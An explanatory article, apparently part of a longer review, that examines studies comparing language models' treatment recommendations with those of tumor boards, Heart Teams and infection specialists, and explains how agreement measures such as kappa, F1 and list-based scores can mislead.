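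The results by cancer stage only partly fit the complexity claim. The model followed the guideline for all ten patients with stage I disease, five of ten with stage II, six of eight with stage III and neither of the two with stage IV. It followed the guideline more often in stage III than in stage II, even though stage III is more advanced. Guidelines for colorectal cancer often let doctors choose between chemotherapy and monitoring in stage II, and having that choice may matter more than how advanced the disease is.

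The individual runs support this. Of the 90 answers, nine had minor deviations and 14 had major ones. In six of the 14, the model misjudged cases where the guideline made further treatment optional. In four, it left out treatment for patients whose risk called for it. Two gave too little weight to cancer in the lining of the abdomen, and two gave too little weight to a second cancer. Of the same 14 answers, six recommended too much treatment, six recommended too little, and two gave no definite recommendation.

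The majority answers followed the guideline slightly less often than single answers, which followed it 67 times out of 90 (74 percent). A majority vote among three answers removes occasional mistakes, but it also discards a correct answer when the other two are wrong. The totals imply that this happened for at least four patients.

### Kappa values that are really percentages

The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa for each group of patients, and every value equals the percentage agreement. The model followed the guideline for 8 of 14 women and 13 of 16 men, and the kappas are 0.57 and 0.81. The researchers explain that with so many possible treatments, chance agreement is very low, so kappa approaches percentage agreement. For the two groups combined (21 of 30), if chance agreement is zero, the formula gives (0.70 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.70.

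Chance agreement depends on how often the model and the guideline recommend each treatment, not on how many treatments exist. Suppose there are 22 options, and the model and the guideline each recommend monitoring for 40 percent of patients, chemotherapy for another 40 percent, and the other 20 treatments for 1 percent each. Chance agreement would be 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.002, or about 32 percent. With 70 percent observed agreement, kappa would be 0.56.

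One of the published kappas, 1.00, comes from a single patient. With one matching case, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 100 percent, so the formula gives zero divided by zero and kappa is undefined. The confidence intervals in the table are also the usual ones for a percentage, so the whole column is better read as percentages.

### Different models, same patients

*Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a tumor board in Aachen, Germany. Half of the 100 patients had bile duct cancer, and half had hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. The last row of the table shows how a program would do if it always gave the board's most common recommendation.

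| | Bile duct cancer: agreement (kappa) | Hepatocellular carcinoma: agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80% (0.69) | 66% (0.60) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% (0.43) | 38% (0.31) |
| Always the most common choice | 56% (0) | 20% (0) |

GPT-5.4's agreement with the board was 14 percentage points lower for hepatocellular carcinoma than for bile duct cancer, but much of this gap probably reflects chance agreement rather than complexity. The board used nine treatment categories for hepatocellular carcinoma and six for bile duct cancer, where surgery alone accounted for 28 of 50 decisions, so matching the board by chance was much easier for bile duct cancer. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, are fairly close.

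The difference between the models came largely from how often they recommended more tests. In the bile duct group, Claude recommended further tests before treatment in 22 cases, compared with five for GPT-5.4 and three for the board. When the models named a treatment, Claude matched the board in 25 of 28 cases (89 percent) and GPT-5.4 in 38 of 45 (84 percent). These figures suggest that Claude rarely named a different treatment from the board's, but they don't show that it is the better model, because it may have named treatments only for the easier patients.

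For hepatocellular carcinoma, Claude asked for tests in 17 cases and the board asked for them in none. In the other 33 cases, Claude matched the board 19 times (58 percent), so it also disagreed more about treatment for this cancer.

Some of the requests for tests may not have been mistakes, since 19 of the 50 patients with bile duct cancer had no tissue sample confirming the diagnosis. However, Palzer and colleagues had told both models to request tests only if they were essential for choosing a treatment. The researchers also asked about each patient only once and entered all the cases in one continuous chat per model, so earlier cases may have influenced later answers.

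For four patients with bile duct cancer, the board recommended surgery and GPT-5.4 didn't. Surgeons completely removed the tumor in two of them, and both were still alive when the researchers checked. In the other two, surgeons found during the operation that they couldn't remove the tumor, and both patients have since died. These outcomes give some support to both recommendations.

A larger study found an equally clear difference between models. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested two Google models on 300 patients in Ankara. Gemini 2.5, whose prompt included the text of a guideline, chose the same treatment category as the tumor board for 85 percent of patients. MedGemma, a smaller model trained on medical data, had no guideline and matched the board for 70 percent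 at a temperature of zero.

Of Gemini's 44 extra matches, 42 came from the 84 patients for whom the board chose monitoring. Gemini agreed with the board for 75 of these patients. MedGemma agreed for only 33 and recommended chemotherapy around the time of surgery for 49. Two senior board members, who didn't know which model had written each answer, judged seven of Gemini's recommendations harmful and 37 of MedGemma's. The study doesn't establish whether the guideline or the model caused the difference, because the researchers never tested MedGemma with the guideline or Gemini without it.

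Agreement was again lower for stage II than for stage III disease. The published percentages imply that MedGemma fully agreed with the board for 72 percent of patients with stage I, 38 percent with stage II, 69 percent with stage III and 56 percent with stage IV.

### When most patients receive chemotherapy

In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 107 consecutive cases of liver, pancreatic or bile duct cancer in South Korea. The models answered each case four times, choosing among surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, monitoring and further evaluation. The multidisciplinary board had chosen chemotherapy in 77 cases and surgery in 25.

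| | First answer | Average of four answers | Most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 64.3% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.2% | 62.9% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6% | 59.3% | 66.3% |
| Always "chemotherapy" | 72.0% | 72.0% | – |

A program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have scored higher than three of the four models on the first answer and come within one patient of the fourth. Over all four answers, it would have scored about the same as Gemini and higher than the rest. The last column leaves out the five to ten cases per model that had no single most frequent answer, so the program's 72 percent isn't directly comparable with the figures there.

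The models, however, identified some of the patients whom the board sent to surgery, which the program couldn't do. Their kappas on the first answer therefore ranged from 0.12 to 0.43, compared with zero for the program.

Jo and colleagues also report F1 scores. For chemotherapy, the score combines the share of the board's chemotherapy patients that a model identified with the share of the model's chemotherapy recommendations that matched the board's. The models scored 0.62 to 0.84 for chemotherapy and 0.40 to 0.52 for surgery, and the researchers conclude that the models identified candidates for chemotherapy more reliably than candidates for surgery. But a program that always answers "chemotherapy" would score 2 × 77 / (107 + 77) = 0.837 for chemotherapy, slightly above the best model's 0.836, so the high scores mostly reflect how common the treatment was.

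The same problem affects the study's evidence on complexity. All four models disagreed with the board in 17 cases, and the odds of this were five times higher for patients whose cancer had returned or who were already in treatment. The board had chosen chemotherapy for 83 percent of the newly diagnosed patients but only 43 percent of the others. A program that always recommended chemotherapy would disagree with the board on 13 of the 77 newly diagnosed patients and 17 of the other 30. That is an odds ratio of 6.4, higher than the one for the four models, even though the program would ignore the details of every case.

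The board's uncertainty may be a better measure of difficulty. Complete disagreement was more common when the board had recorded little consensus, but there were only seven such cases, and the adjusted odds ratio of 10 had a wide confidence interval (1.5 to 69).

Some disagreements were also smaller than they appear. The researchers classified each plan by its first treatment, so chemotherapy followed by surgery counted as chemotherapy. If the board chose immediate surgery and the model recommended chemotherapy first, this counted as a disagreement, even though both plans included surgery.

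Repeating the questions changed the ranking. GPT-4o ranked highest when the models were scored on their first answers, but Gemini 3 Pro did when they were scored on their most frequent answers. Claude's first answers matched the board in 49 percent of cases, while its next three sets of answers averaged about 63 percent. A study that asked each question only once, as most do, could have reported either figure.

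### Heart Teams

The Heart Team is heart specialists' equivalent of the tumor board. It includes cardiologists and surgeons, and it decides whether a patient should have open surgery, a less invasive procedure through a blood vessel, or drugs alone.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Treatment Decision-Making* (Mola, Yıldırım and Gül, 2025) compared the treatment choices of two older models, o1 and GPT-4o, with those of a team in Ankara for 128 patients with narrowed heart arteries. The team chose bypass surgery for 100 patients, a procedure to widen the arteries for 16 and drugs for 12. o1 matched the team's choice for 89 patients (70 percent, kappa 0.17), and GPT-4o matched it for 54 (42 percent, kappa 0.03). Choosing bypass surgery for every patient would have matched the team's choice for 78 percent.

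Neither model identified any of the 12 patients whom the team treated with drugs alone. The paper still reports an accuracy of 90.6 percent for o1 on drug treatment, because o1 never recommended drugs alone and was therefore counted as correct for the 116 patients who didn't receive that treatment.

Disagreement among doctors can't easily explain the low kappas. *The Utility of the SYNTAX Score II and SYNTAX Score 2020* cites kappas of 0.58 and 0.82 between Heart Teams in two earlier studies of similar decisions. Those patients may have been more evenly divided between treatments, which makes a high kappa easier to reach, but the difference in kappas is large.

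GPT-4o also erred in opposite directions in different studies. In Ankara, it recommended the artery-widening procedure for 54 of the 100 patients whom the team would have sent for bypass surgery. In *Comparing AI-Driven and Heart Team Decision-Making in Multivessel Coronary Artery Disease*, which covers 137 patients, it recommended bypass surgery for 35 of the 63 patients for whom the team preferred the artery-widening procedure. Agreement there was 65 percent, lower than o1's in Ankara, but kappa was higher, at 0.28, because the team had divided its patients almost evenly between the two treatments. A model's tendency to recommend one treatment in one study is therefore poor evidence that it will do the same with another prompt and other patients.

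Agreement was higher for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Salihu, Meier and colleagues report in *A study of ChatGPT in facilitating Heart Team decisions* that GPT-4 recommended the same treatment as a Swiss team for 77 percent of 150 patients. The team had chosen a new valve inserted through a blood vessel for 70 patients, open surgery for 60 and drugs for 20.

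The researchers also tested a simple decision tree based on the European guideline. It matched the team's decisions for 109 patients (73 percent), counting the six for whom it gave no answer as misses. GPT-4's lead over the tree is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The text implies that GPT-4 matched 13 of the 20 decisions to use drugs alone, but a table gives eight. If the table is right, GPT-4 matched the team for 110 patients, one more than the tree.

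### How a summary can leak the answer

Researchers remove the decision from the record before they question the model, but other parts of a case summary can still reveal it. For example, a board might decide against surgery for an 80-year-old because she gets breathless on the stairs. Someone who summarizes the case a year later, knowing the decision, will probably mention the breathlessness, but might have left it out if the board had chosen surgery. The summary then includes the board's reasons, from which the decision may be easy to guess.

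A summary can also include a test that doctors order only when they are planning an operation, or a result that arrived after the meeting. If clues like these let the model infer the board's decision in a fifth of the cases, and it agreed with the board on 60 percent of the rest, its score would rise from 60 to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 68 percent.

The Swiss summaries contained a milder version of this problem. One of their 14 items was a geriatric assessment whose overall verdict favored a valve procedure for all 60 patients the team sent to surgery and for 58 of the 70 who were to receive a valve through a blood vessel, but for only six of the 20 who received drugs alone. The assessment was done before the meeting, so the team had it too. But GPT-4 didn't have to work out from the patient's condition whether a procedure was worth the risk, because a specialist had already answered much of that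 question.

In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of summaries. They gave nine older models the records of 80 Berlin patients with aortic stenosis, either as the original letters and scan reports or as short summaries written by doctors. They tested each version with and without a summary of the guideline.

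| | Highest kappa with the Heart Team |
|---|---|
| Original reports | 0.22 |
| Original reports and guideline | 0.40 |
| Doctors' summaries and guideline | 0.63 |

Roeschl and colleagues think the models had trouble with long, cluttered text, which is probably part of the explanation. But the doctors based their summaries on a template covering every patient characteristic on the Heart Team's meeting form. The original reports given to the models did not include that form. So besides being shorter, the summaries indicated which facts the team had considered relevant. Summaries written by doctors who had seen only the original reports would help separate these two effects.

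Researchers in some of the cancer studies were more careful about timing. Jo and colleagues used documents prepared before the board met, and Palzer and colleagues used the forms doctors had filled in to register patients for the meeting. The German researchers who tested GPT-5.4 wrote their summaries after the meeting, using hospital records and the board's documentation, so the risk of leakage was greater.

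A summary written before the specialists meet can leave out facts that later decide the case. In a Bosnian study of breast cancer, for example, the chatbot and the specialists often disagreed because the prompt didn't mention a patient's frailty or what the hospital could provide.

Researchers could check for both faults by giving the same summaries to specialists who weren't on the board, much as the MYCIN study did in 1979. If these specialists nearly always matched the board, the cases would be either easy or full of clues, and a high score for the model would mean little. If they did as badly as the model, the summaries would be the first thing to suspect.

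## Studies that follow patients as decisions are made

Researchers who work from old records choose which patients to include, and can easily end up with the ones whose files are in good order. This is less likely in a study that enrolls patients as they come to the tumor board. If the researchers take every patient in order, the study has the same mix of easy and difficult cases as the hospital. The model also receives only what the hospital knew at the time, which may be incomplete or wrong. If someone writes the case summary before the board meets, the board's reasons can't influence it.

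*The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings*, a systematic review, found agreement rates from 16 to 100 percent, judged a third of the studies to have a high level of bias, and called for robust prospective comparisons. Several now exist, but not all have every advantage of a prospective design. For example, in *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer*, researchers in Hamburg enrolled 45 of the 74 patients they screened, and they filled in the model's data sheets after the board had met, although nearly all the information came from the referral form.

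### Radiotherapy for brain tumors

Between May 2024 and May 2025, Tini and colleagues enrolled 101 consecutive patients whose tumor board was considering radiotherapy after surgery. About half had glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, and a quarter had meningiomas, which are usually benign. The researchers gave GPT-4 a short summary of each patient's age, sex, general fitness, tumor type, earlier treatment and scans. They asked it whether to give radiotherapy and, if so, to what area and at what dose. They started a new chat for each patient and asked no follow-up questions.

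They also gave the same summaries to an experienced radiation oncologist from outside the board who didn't know what the board or GPT-4 had recommended. Most studies of past decisions lack this check.

| Comparison | Agreement | Published kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the board | 76% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 and the specialist | 79% | 0.58 |
| Specialist and the board | 90% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 and the guideline, clear cases only | 77% | 0.42 |
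| GPT-4 and its own answers 30 days later | 99% | 0.96 |

The specialist agreed with the board significantly more often than GPT-4 did (p = 0.004). Since both worked from the same text, missing information is unlikely to explain most of GPT-4's 24 disagreements with the board. But this was only one specialist, who may have shared the board's habits, and another might have agreed with the board less often.

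When the researchers repeated the questions 30 days later with the same version of GPT-4, it changed its yes-or-no answer for only one patient. Its disagreements with the board were therefore not random, and taking the majority of several answers would have made almost no difference. Where GPT-4 and a human expert both recommended radiotherapy, GPT-4's dose was within an acceptable range for 82 percent of patients, but it did less well at choosing the area to treat.

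### Figures that don't fit

GPT-4's published kappa with the board is 0.606, but the highest value possible given their disagreements is about 0.53. With 76 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.606 requires chance agreement of 39 percent, but with these disagreements it can't be below 49 percent. The figure could have come from a comparison with three or more possible answers, for instance if the researchers had counted unclear answers separately, but the paper describes only a yes-or-no comparison and doesn't explain the value.

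All four kappas for separate tumor types are also higher than the published percentages allow. The paper reports 72 percent agreement for ten patients with rare tumors, but with ten patients the figure must be a multiple of 10 percent.

Other figures in the paper suggest that GPT-4 recommended radiotherapy for about 60 percent of patients and the board for about half. If so, GPT-4's correct kappa with the board would be about 0.5, which is "moderate" agreement rather than the "substantial" agreement reported. The specialist's would be about 0.8 instead of 0.72. The published kappas therefore probably make GPT-4's agreement with the board look closer to the specialist's than it was.

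Some patients also seem to be missing. The researchers report excluding nobody, but the percentages for the three levels of complexity fit 95 patients, not 101.

| Complexity | Patients listed | Patients the percentages fit | GPT-4 agreed with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (compared with the guideline) | 61 | 60 | 46 |
| Intermediate (compared with the board) | 26 | 24 | 17 |
| High (compared with the board) | 14 | 11 | 10 |

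The missing patients matter most for the complex cases, where GPT-4 apparently did best. If it disagreed with the board on all three missing patients, its agreement on complex cases would fall from 91 to 71 percent. The main advantage of enrolling consecutive patients is that none can be left out unnoticed, so the paper should have explained why some are missing.

### Too much radiotherapy, or too little

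In 18 of its 24 disagreements with the board, GPT-4 recommended radiotherapy and the board did not. For one of these patients, a frail 80-year-old with a meningioma found by chance, the board chose observation. The systematic review also lists overtreatment of frail patients as a limitation of the models.

GPT-4 left out radiotherapy for 14 patients when the guideline advised it. One of them had a newly diagnosed glioblastoma, which surgeons had removed as completely as they could. Leaving out radiotherapy could have shortened that patient's life.

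But most of these 14 omissions probably agreed with the specialists. In the whole study, the board recommended radiotherapy for only six patients when GPT-4 didn't, so it must also have left out radiotherapy for at least eight of the 14.

The totals support the same conclusion. Among the 60 low-complexity patients, the guideline recommended radiotherapy for 52 and GPT-4 for 38. Across all three groups, GPT-4 but not the board recommended it for 18 patients, and the board but not GPT-4 for six. Subtracting the disagreements in the other two groups leaves 11 and five low-complexity patients, respectively. The board must therefore have recommended radiotherapy for about 32 low-complexity patients, though the missing cases could change this slightly. GPT-4's total was between the guideline's and the board's, and closer to the board's.

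Tini and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have learned from its training text that doctors sometimes depart from guidelines. The counts are compatible with this but don't establish it, because a model that had learned the guideline imperfectly could also have fallen between the guideline and the doctors' decisions.

### Incomplete referrals

Specialists on the board use the referral form to see what they need to discuss, and they can fill in missing details from memory, the scans or the patient's file. A model that receives only the form has to treat it as complete. In the Hamburg study, none of the 45 forms recorded the patient's treatment preference, and only one gave information on weight loss.

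GPT-4 agreed with the Hamburg board on the general treatment strategy for 33 of the 45 patients (73 percent). The researchers attributed three of the 12 disagreements to the referral form:

- One form didn't mention that three attempts at a biopsy had failed. GPT-4 recommended a biopsy, while the board went ahead with chemotherapy before surgery.
- Another gave a high level of CA19-9, a substance in the blood that pancreatic cancer can raise. GPT-4 recommended treatment before surgery. The level had since returned to normal after doctors drained a blocked bile duct, and the board recommended surgery.
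- The last wrongly stated that the cancer had spread. GPT-4 recommended palliative treatment, but the board wanted to check a suspicious spot on the lung first.

GPT-4's recommendations were reasonable for the patients described on these forms, but not for the actual patients. Someone preparing the same cases a year later might well have corrected the forms, which would have raised the model's score. The uncorrected forms are better for predicting how a model would perform in a working hospital, but worse for measuring how well it reasons, because mistakes made in filling them in lower the model's score.

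Agreement was 90 percent when the board chose palliative drug treatment or treatment before surgery, 63 percent when it chose surgery, and 50 percent when it wanted more tests. The last figure comes from only six patients, but recognizing when the available information isn't good enough is a large part of a board's work. For one patient, according to the scan report, the image quality was too poor to tell whether surgeons could remove the tumor. The board asked for a new scan, but GPT-4 recommended surgery.

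The researchers then gave GPT-4 the abstracts of 41 important studies of pancreatic cancer and asked it to reconsider. It changed its strategy for one patient and still disagreed with the board. More medical knowledge was very unlikely to help where the problem was a wrong fact on a form.

### Advice shown after the decision

In all these cases the board worked without the model. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a study at a university hospital in Mainz, Germany, the people making the decision saw the model's advice. The study tested two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, that can run on an ordinary laptop, so patients' data never left the hospital.

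The board's members didn't know in advance which patients were in the study. The ethics committee required them to reach a decision before seeing the models' advice, and allowed them to change that decision only if the advice included something they had overlooked or misjudged.

| | gemma-3-12b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Same aim as the board (cure or palliation) | 16 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Same first-line treatment as the board | 6 of 17 (35%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
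| Ratings that found possibly hazardous advice | 25 of 93 (27%) | 14 of 83 (17%) |
| Ratings that saw a possible improvement to the decision | 28 of 93 (30%) | 19 of 83 (23%) |

With 17 patients, the agreement figures are very uncertain. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for gemma-3-12b's 35 percent runs from 14 to 62 percent. gpt-oss-20b scored low on the aim of treatment because in seven cases it recommended more examinations instead of giving a clear recommendation. It agreed with the board in the other ten, so the low score doesn't show that it mixed up curable and incurable patients. It recommended PET-CT, a whole-body scan, especially often, and for five patients it made any further recommendation conditional on one.

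The board changed one of its 17 recommendations because gemma-3-12b's output included an unrelated CT finding that nobody had followed up. The board added the missing examination to its plan. This was the most useful contribution from either model, but it didn't concern the choice of cancer treatment, so a score based on matching treatments would not have counted it.

Board members saw a possible improvement in 23 to 30 percent of ratings, far more often than the board changed its recommendation. The rules on changes may explain part of this difference, and people who have just agreed on a plan may also be reluctant to reopen it. Showing the model's advice before the board agrees on a plan would avoid that reluctance, but it could lead doctors to rely on the model too much. The researchers estimate that testing for an improvement in the board's recommendations would require a study of 240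 patients.

### Bloodstream infections

Bacteria in the blood can kill within days, and doctors usually have to start antibiotics before they know exactly which organism they are treating. In 2023, Maillard and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 44 consecutive patients at a French hospital, each with a first positive blood culture. They judged the model's plans at the time of the culture and on the third day, according to *Bug in the Program*, a summary by SHEA, an American society for hospital epidemiology. They compared these plans with those of the infectious disease specialists treating the patients.

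GPT-4's overall plan was optimal for one patient, satisfactory for 17 (39 percent), inadequate but not harmful for 19, and harmful for seven (16 percent). The model gave the same diagnosis as the specialist for 59 percent of patients, and its first choice of antibiotics was adequate for 64 percent. A complete plan needs the right diagnosis, tests, drugs and follow-up, so a model can often be right on each part but rarely right on all of them.

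*Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review, notes that the harmful advice included antibiotics that wouldn't work against the organism and failures to treat the source of the infection, for example by draining an abscess. The researchers rated the antibiotics as harmful for at most three patients, so at least four of the seven harmful plans were harmful for another reason. A study that compared only the choice of drug would have missed those faults.

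These results are dated because they come from GPT-4 in its first year. A slightly later study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought prompting in a GPT chatbot for BCID2 interpretation and stewardship* (Tassone, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2025), gave GPT-4 more help by supplying treatment guidelines and instructions to reason step by step. The researchers tested it on 43 consecutive cases at a veterans' hospital in Virginia in early 2024. They compared GPT-4's recommendations with the advice the hospital's antibiotic team wrote soon after a rapid test had identified the organism.

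Two infectious disease physicians judged nearly every case. They could read the patient's record only up to when the team wrote its note, so neither the chatbot nor the team was judged using later test results. They found harmful or inadequate advice in 13 percent of evaluations of the chatbot and 4 percent of evaluations of the team (p = 0.047).

That p-value assumes the 84 evaluations are independent, but most patients contributed two of them. The chatbot failed for eight patients and the team apparently for two. If these were ten different patients, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 11 percent of the time. However, in one of the team's two failures, someone had selected the wrong species of *Klebsiella* on a form but recommended the right treatment. For antibiotic advice alone, the count is eight to one, which is stronger evidence that the team did better.

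The chatbot also rarely recommended stopping antibiotics, even when the bacteria had probably come from the patient's skin and not the blood. Tassone and colleagues hadn't given it the number of positive blood samples, one of the main things doctors use to tell the difference. As in Hamburg, missing information explains part of what looks like poor judgment.

### Larger studies from 2026

*Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026) is the most informative of the newer studies, partly because it tests whether a board behaves differently when it knows its decisions will be compared with a model's. Researchers in Split, Croatia, took 50 lung cancer cases that the board had decided before it knew of the study and 50 that it decided afterwards. They gave GPT-5-Thinking and a DeepSeek model the original documents, with identifying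 details and the board's conclusion removed. In 38 of the 100 cases, doctors had not yet established the stage of the cancer.

Two lung cancer specialists from other hospitals graded the results from 1 to 5. The board averaged 4.14 before it knew about the comparison and 4.34 afterwards. The researchers conclude that knowing made no measurable difference, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.46, so the board could have improved by almost half a point.

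GPT-5-Thinking scored higher than the board in both groups, at 4.90 and 4.79. These figures average its scores for advice on scans, tissue tests and treatment, whereas the board received one overall grade. For treatment alone, GPT-5-Thinking scored 4.82 in the first group and 4.46 in the second, where it was only 0.12 above the board's overall grade. Before discussion, the graders gave identical scores to just 31 percent of the board's decisions. The study is good evidence that the model gave high-quality advice, but weaker evidence that its advice was better than the board's.

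A study in Hyderabad, India, measured how often ChatGPT agreed with a tumour board. ChatGPT fully agreed with the board on the main question for 58 of 106 patients (55 percent), partly agreed for 35 and disagreed for 13, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* The often quoted figure of 71 percent counts each partial agreement as half. Among the partial agreements, the reviewers preferred ChatGPT's recommendation 21 times and the board's 14 times, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 31 percent of the time. The article lists the model as "GPT-4 or GPT-5", so the score is hard to apply to either.

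The largest comparison uses 844 consecutive patients with a common type of early breast cancer. In *Analysis of large language model decision making*, Buonaiuto et al. (2026) compared GPT-4o's advice on treatment after surgery with decisions that doctors had recorded before and after a genetic test of the tumor. Because doctors recorded a decision at both points, the comparison can show whether the model responds to a new result as they do.

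The sample is less suitable for another of the study's questions, whether GPT-4o orders the genetic test for the right patients. All 844 had the test because their doctors had recommended it, so a program that recommended it to everyone would agree with the doctors every time. Enrolling consecutive patients doesn't prevent selection when an earlier decision determines who can enter the study.

### The treatment patients received

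Every patient in the radiotherapy study received the treatment the board had chosen. Longer follow-up would give some information about the disagreements, but some outcomes would be more informative than others. If the frail 80-year-old's meningioma never grew, radiotherapy would have been unnecessary, and the board would have been right. If it did grow, nobody could be sure that radiotherapy would have stopped it. Similarly, a patient who did well after radiotherapy that GPT-4 had advised against might have done just as well without it.

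A study that hides the model's advice from doctors also can't show how they would respond to it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports a deployment in which the model gave harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent of encounters. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59 percent of those cases, or about one in 22 of all encounters. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Researchers could have estimated the 7.8 percent by comparing the model with specialists in the background, but they could measure the 59 percent only by letting doctors see the advice. To find out whether the advice improves doctors' decisions, researchers would also need similar cases in which doctors decide without it, as in a randomized trial.

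## Several treatment options at once, and the harm in each

Chatbots often answer a treatment question with a list, and a longer list is more likely to contain the specialist's choice. Suppose a condition has six treatments and nothing in the case summary favors any of them. A model that picks one at random will match the specialist's choice about 17 percent of the time. If it picks four at random, the list will include that choice about 67 percent of the time, even though it uses no more information about the patient.

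The score rises further if the specialist also names more than one treatment. If the specialist names two and one shared treatment counts as a match, four random picks from six treatments will match 93 percent of the time, because only one of the 15 possible pairs includes none of the four picks.

Some treatments are much more common than others, which makes matching even easier. If specialists choose the six treatments for 50, 20, 10, 10, 5 and 5 percent of patients, a program that always lists the four most common ones will include the specialist's choice for 90 percent of patients. A study that scores lists of treatments should therefore report how well a fixed list of the same length would do.

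Researchers can also correct for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does. With six equally likely treatments, a model that names four and includes the specialist's choice 80 percent of the time scores (0.80 − 4/6) / (1 − 4/6) = 0.40. A model that names one treatment and matches the specialist 50 percent of the time also scores (0.50 − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6) = 0.40, although its raw score is 30 percentage points lower.

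### Scoring a pair of lists

A hypothetical patient has knee arthritis. A specialist lists three treatments in order of preference: exercise therapy, an anti-inflammatory gel and a steroid injection. A model lists five: anti-inflammatory tablets, exercise therapy, weight loss, a steroid injection and knee replacement. Only exercise therapy and the steroid injection appear on both lists.

| Measure | What it compares | Score |
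|---|---|---|
| First-choice match | The model's top treatment and the specialist's | No match (0%) |
| Any-match | The specialist's top treatment and the model's whole list | Match (100%) |
| Precision | Shared treatments as a share of the model's list | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Recall | Shared treatments as a share of the specialist's list | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| List overlap | Shared treatments as a share of all the treatments on either list | 2 of 6 (33%) |
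| F1 | Precision and recall combined | 50% |

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when precision and recall are both high. The same pair of lists scores anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the measure. If anti-inflammatory gel and tablets count as one treatment, recall rises to 100 percent and list overlap to 60 percent, but the first choices still don't match.

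The next table changes only the length of the model's list.

| Model's list | Any-match | Precision | Recall | List overlap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two treatments only | Yes | 50% | 33% | 25% | 40% |
| All five | Yes | 40% | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| All five, plus five unsuitable ones | Yes | 20% | 67% | 18% | 31% |

Adding a treatment to the model's list can never lower its any-match score or recall, so a study that reports only those two measures favors models that give long lists. Precision, list overlap and F1 all fall when the model adds treatments the specialist didn't name.

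Precision can be too harsh, though. If a hospital's records show only the one treatment a patient received, a list of five can't score more than 20 percent, even if the specialist would have accepted all five. The MYCIN evaluators avoided this problem by judging whether each prescription was acceptable, but most later studies have only a record of the treatment someone chose.

None of these measures distinguishes alternatives from parts of a single plan. "Surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy" might be three treatments to choose from or three that the patient should receive one after another. Someone has to read the model's answer and decide which it is before counting anything.

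### Lists from older models

In one of the best-known early studies, published in *JAMA Oncology* in 2023, Chen, Kann and colleagues gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 104 prompts about cancer treatment and compared its answers with treatment guidelines. ChatGPT named at least one recommended treatment in 98 percent of its answers, but in about a third of those it also named one that the guidelines did not recommend. Counting only the answers in which every treatment agreed with the guidelines lowers the score to about 65 percent.

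The model is long out of date, but the gap between those two scores is still a good reason to check which one a study reports. A cancer specialist could probably have crossed out the unsuitable treatments, but a patient would have had no easy way to identify them.

*Assessing the role of advanced artificial intelligence as a tool* asked ChatGPT which treatments were available for each of 20 patients with head and neck cancer, and which would lead to the best prognosis. ChatGPT 4.0 named four options for six patients, five for another six and six for the remaining eight, an average of 5.1. ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 4.85. The tumor board usually recommended one treatment and never more than two.

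These counts exaggerate the difference. The researchers gave ChatGPT a point for every type of treatment it mentioned, so surgery and radiotherapy counted as two even if the patient would receive both. Counting the board's plans the same way gives an average of 2.1, because the board planned surgery followed by radiotherapy for most of its patients. ChatGPT 4.0 still mentioned more than twice as many treatments as the board, but not five times as many.

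ChatGPT 4.0 and the board preferred exactly the same treatment for 16 of the 20 patients. For two more, either ChatGPT or the board named two alternatives and the other chose one of them. Agreement on the first choice was therefore 80 percent, or 90 percent if those two patients are counted as matches. ChatGPT 3.5 scored 70 or 80 percent, depending on whether such partial matches are counted. It preferred surgery for two patients whose tumors had spread so far that the board chose radiotherapy and chemotherapy instead. It also suggested immunotherapy for 60 percent of the patients, although approvals at the time covered only head and neck cancer that had returned or spread to other organs.

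The reviewers' ratings didn't always reflect these differences. For one of the two patients with very extensive tumors, both reviewers gave ChatGPT 3.5 full marks for its clinical recommendation, although it preferred surgery. ChatGPT 4.0, which recommended the same treatment as the board, got four out of five from each reviewer. Both versions listed six options. If ChatGPT 3.5's list included the board's treatment, the reviewers may have given it credit for that and overlooked which option it preferred.

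### Mental health advice in 2026

Newer models still produce long lists. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, about 19 invented people. Seventeen of the people had a condition such as depression, panic disorder or schizophrenia, and two had normal grief or everyday stress. The researchers wrote each case in three ways, as a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. They then asked an open question about what the model would recommend, or a narrower one about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. Each model answered every version three times, producing 35,055 responses.

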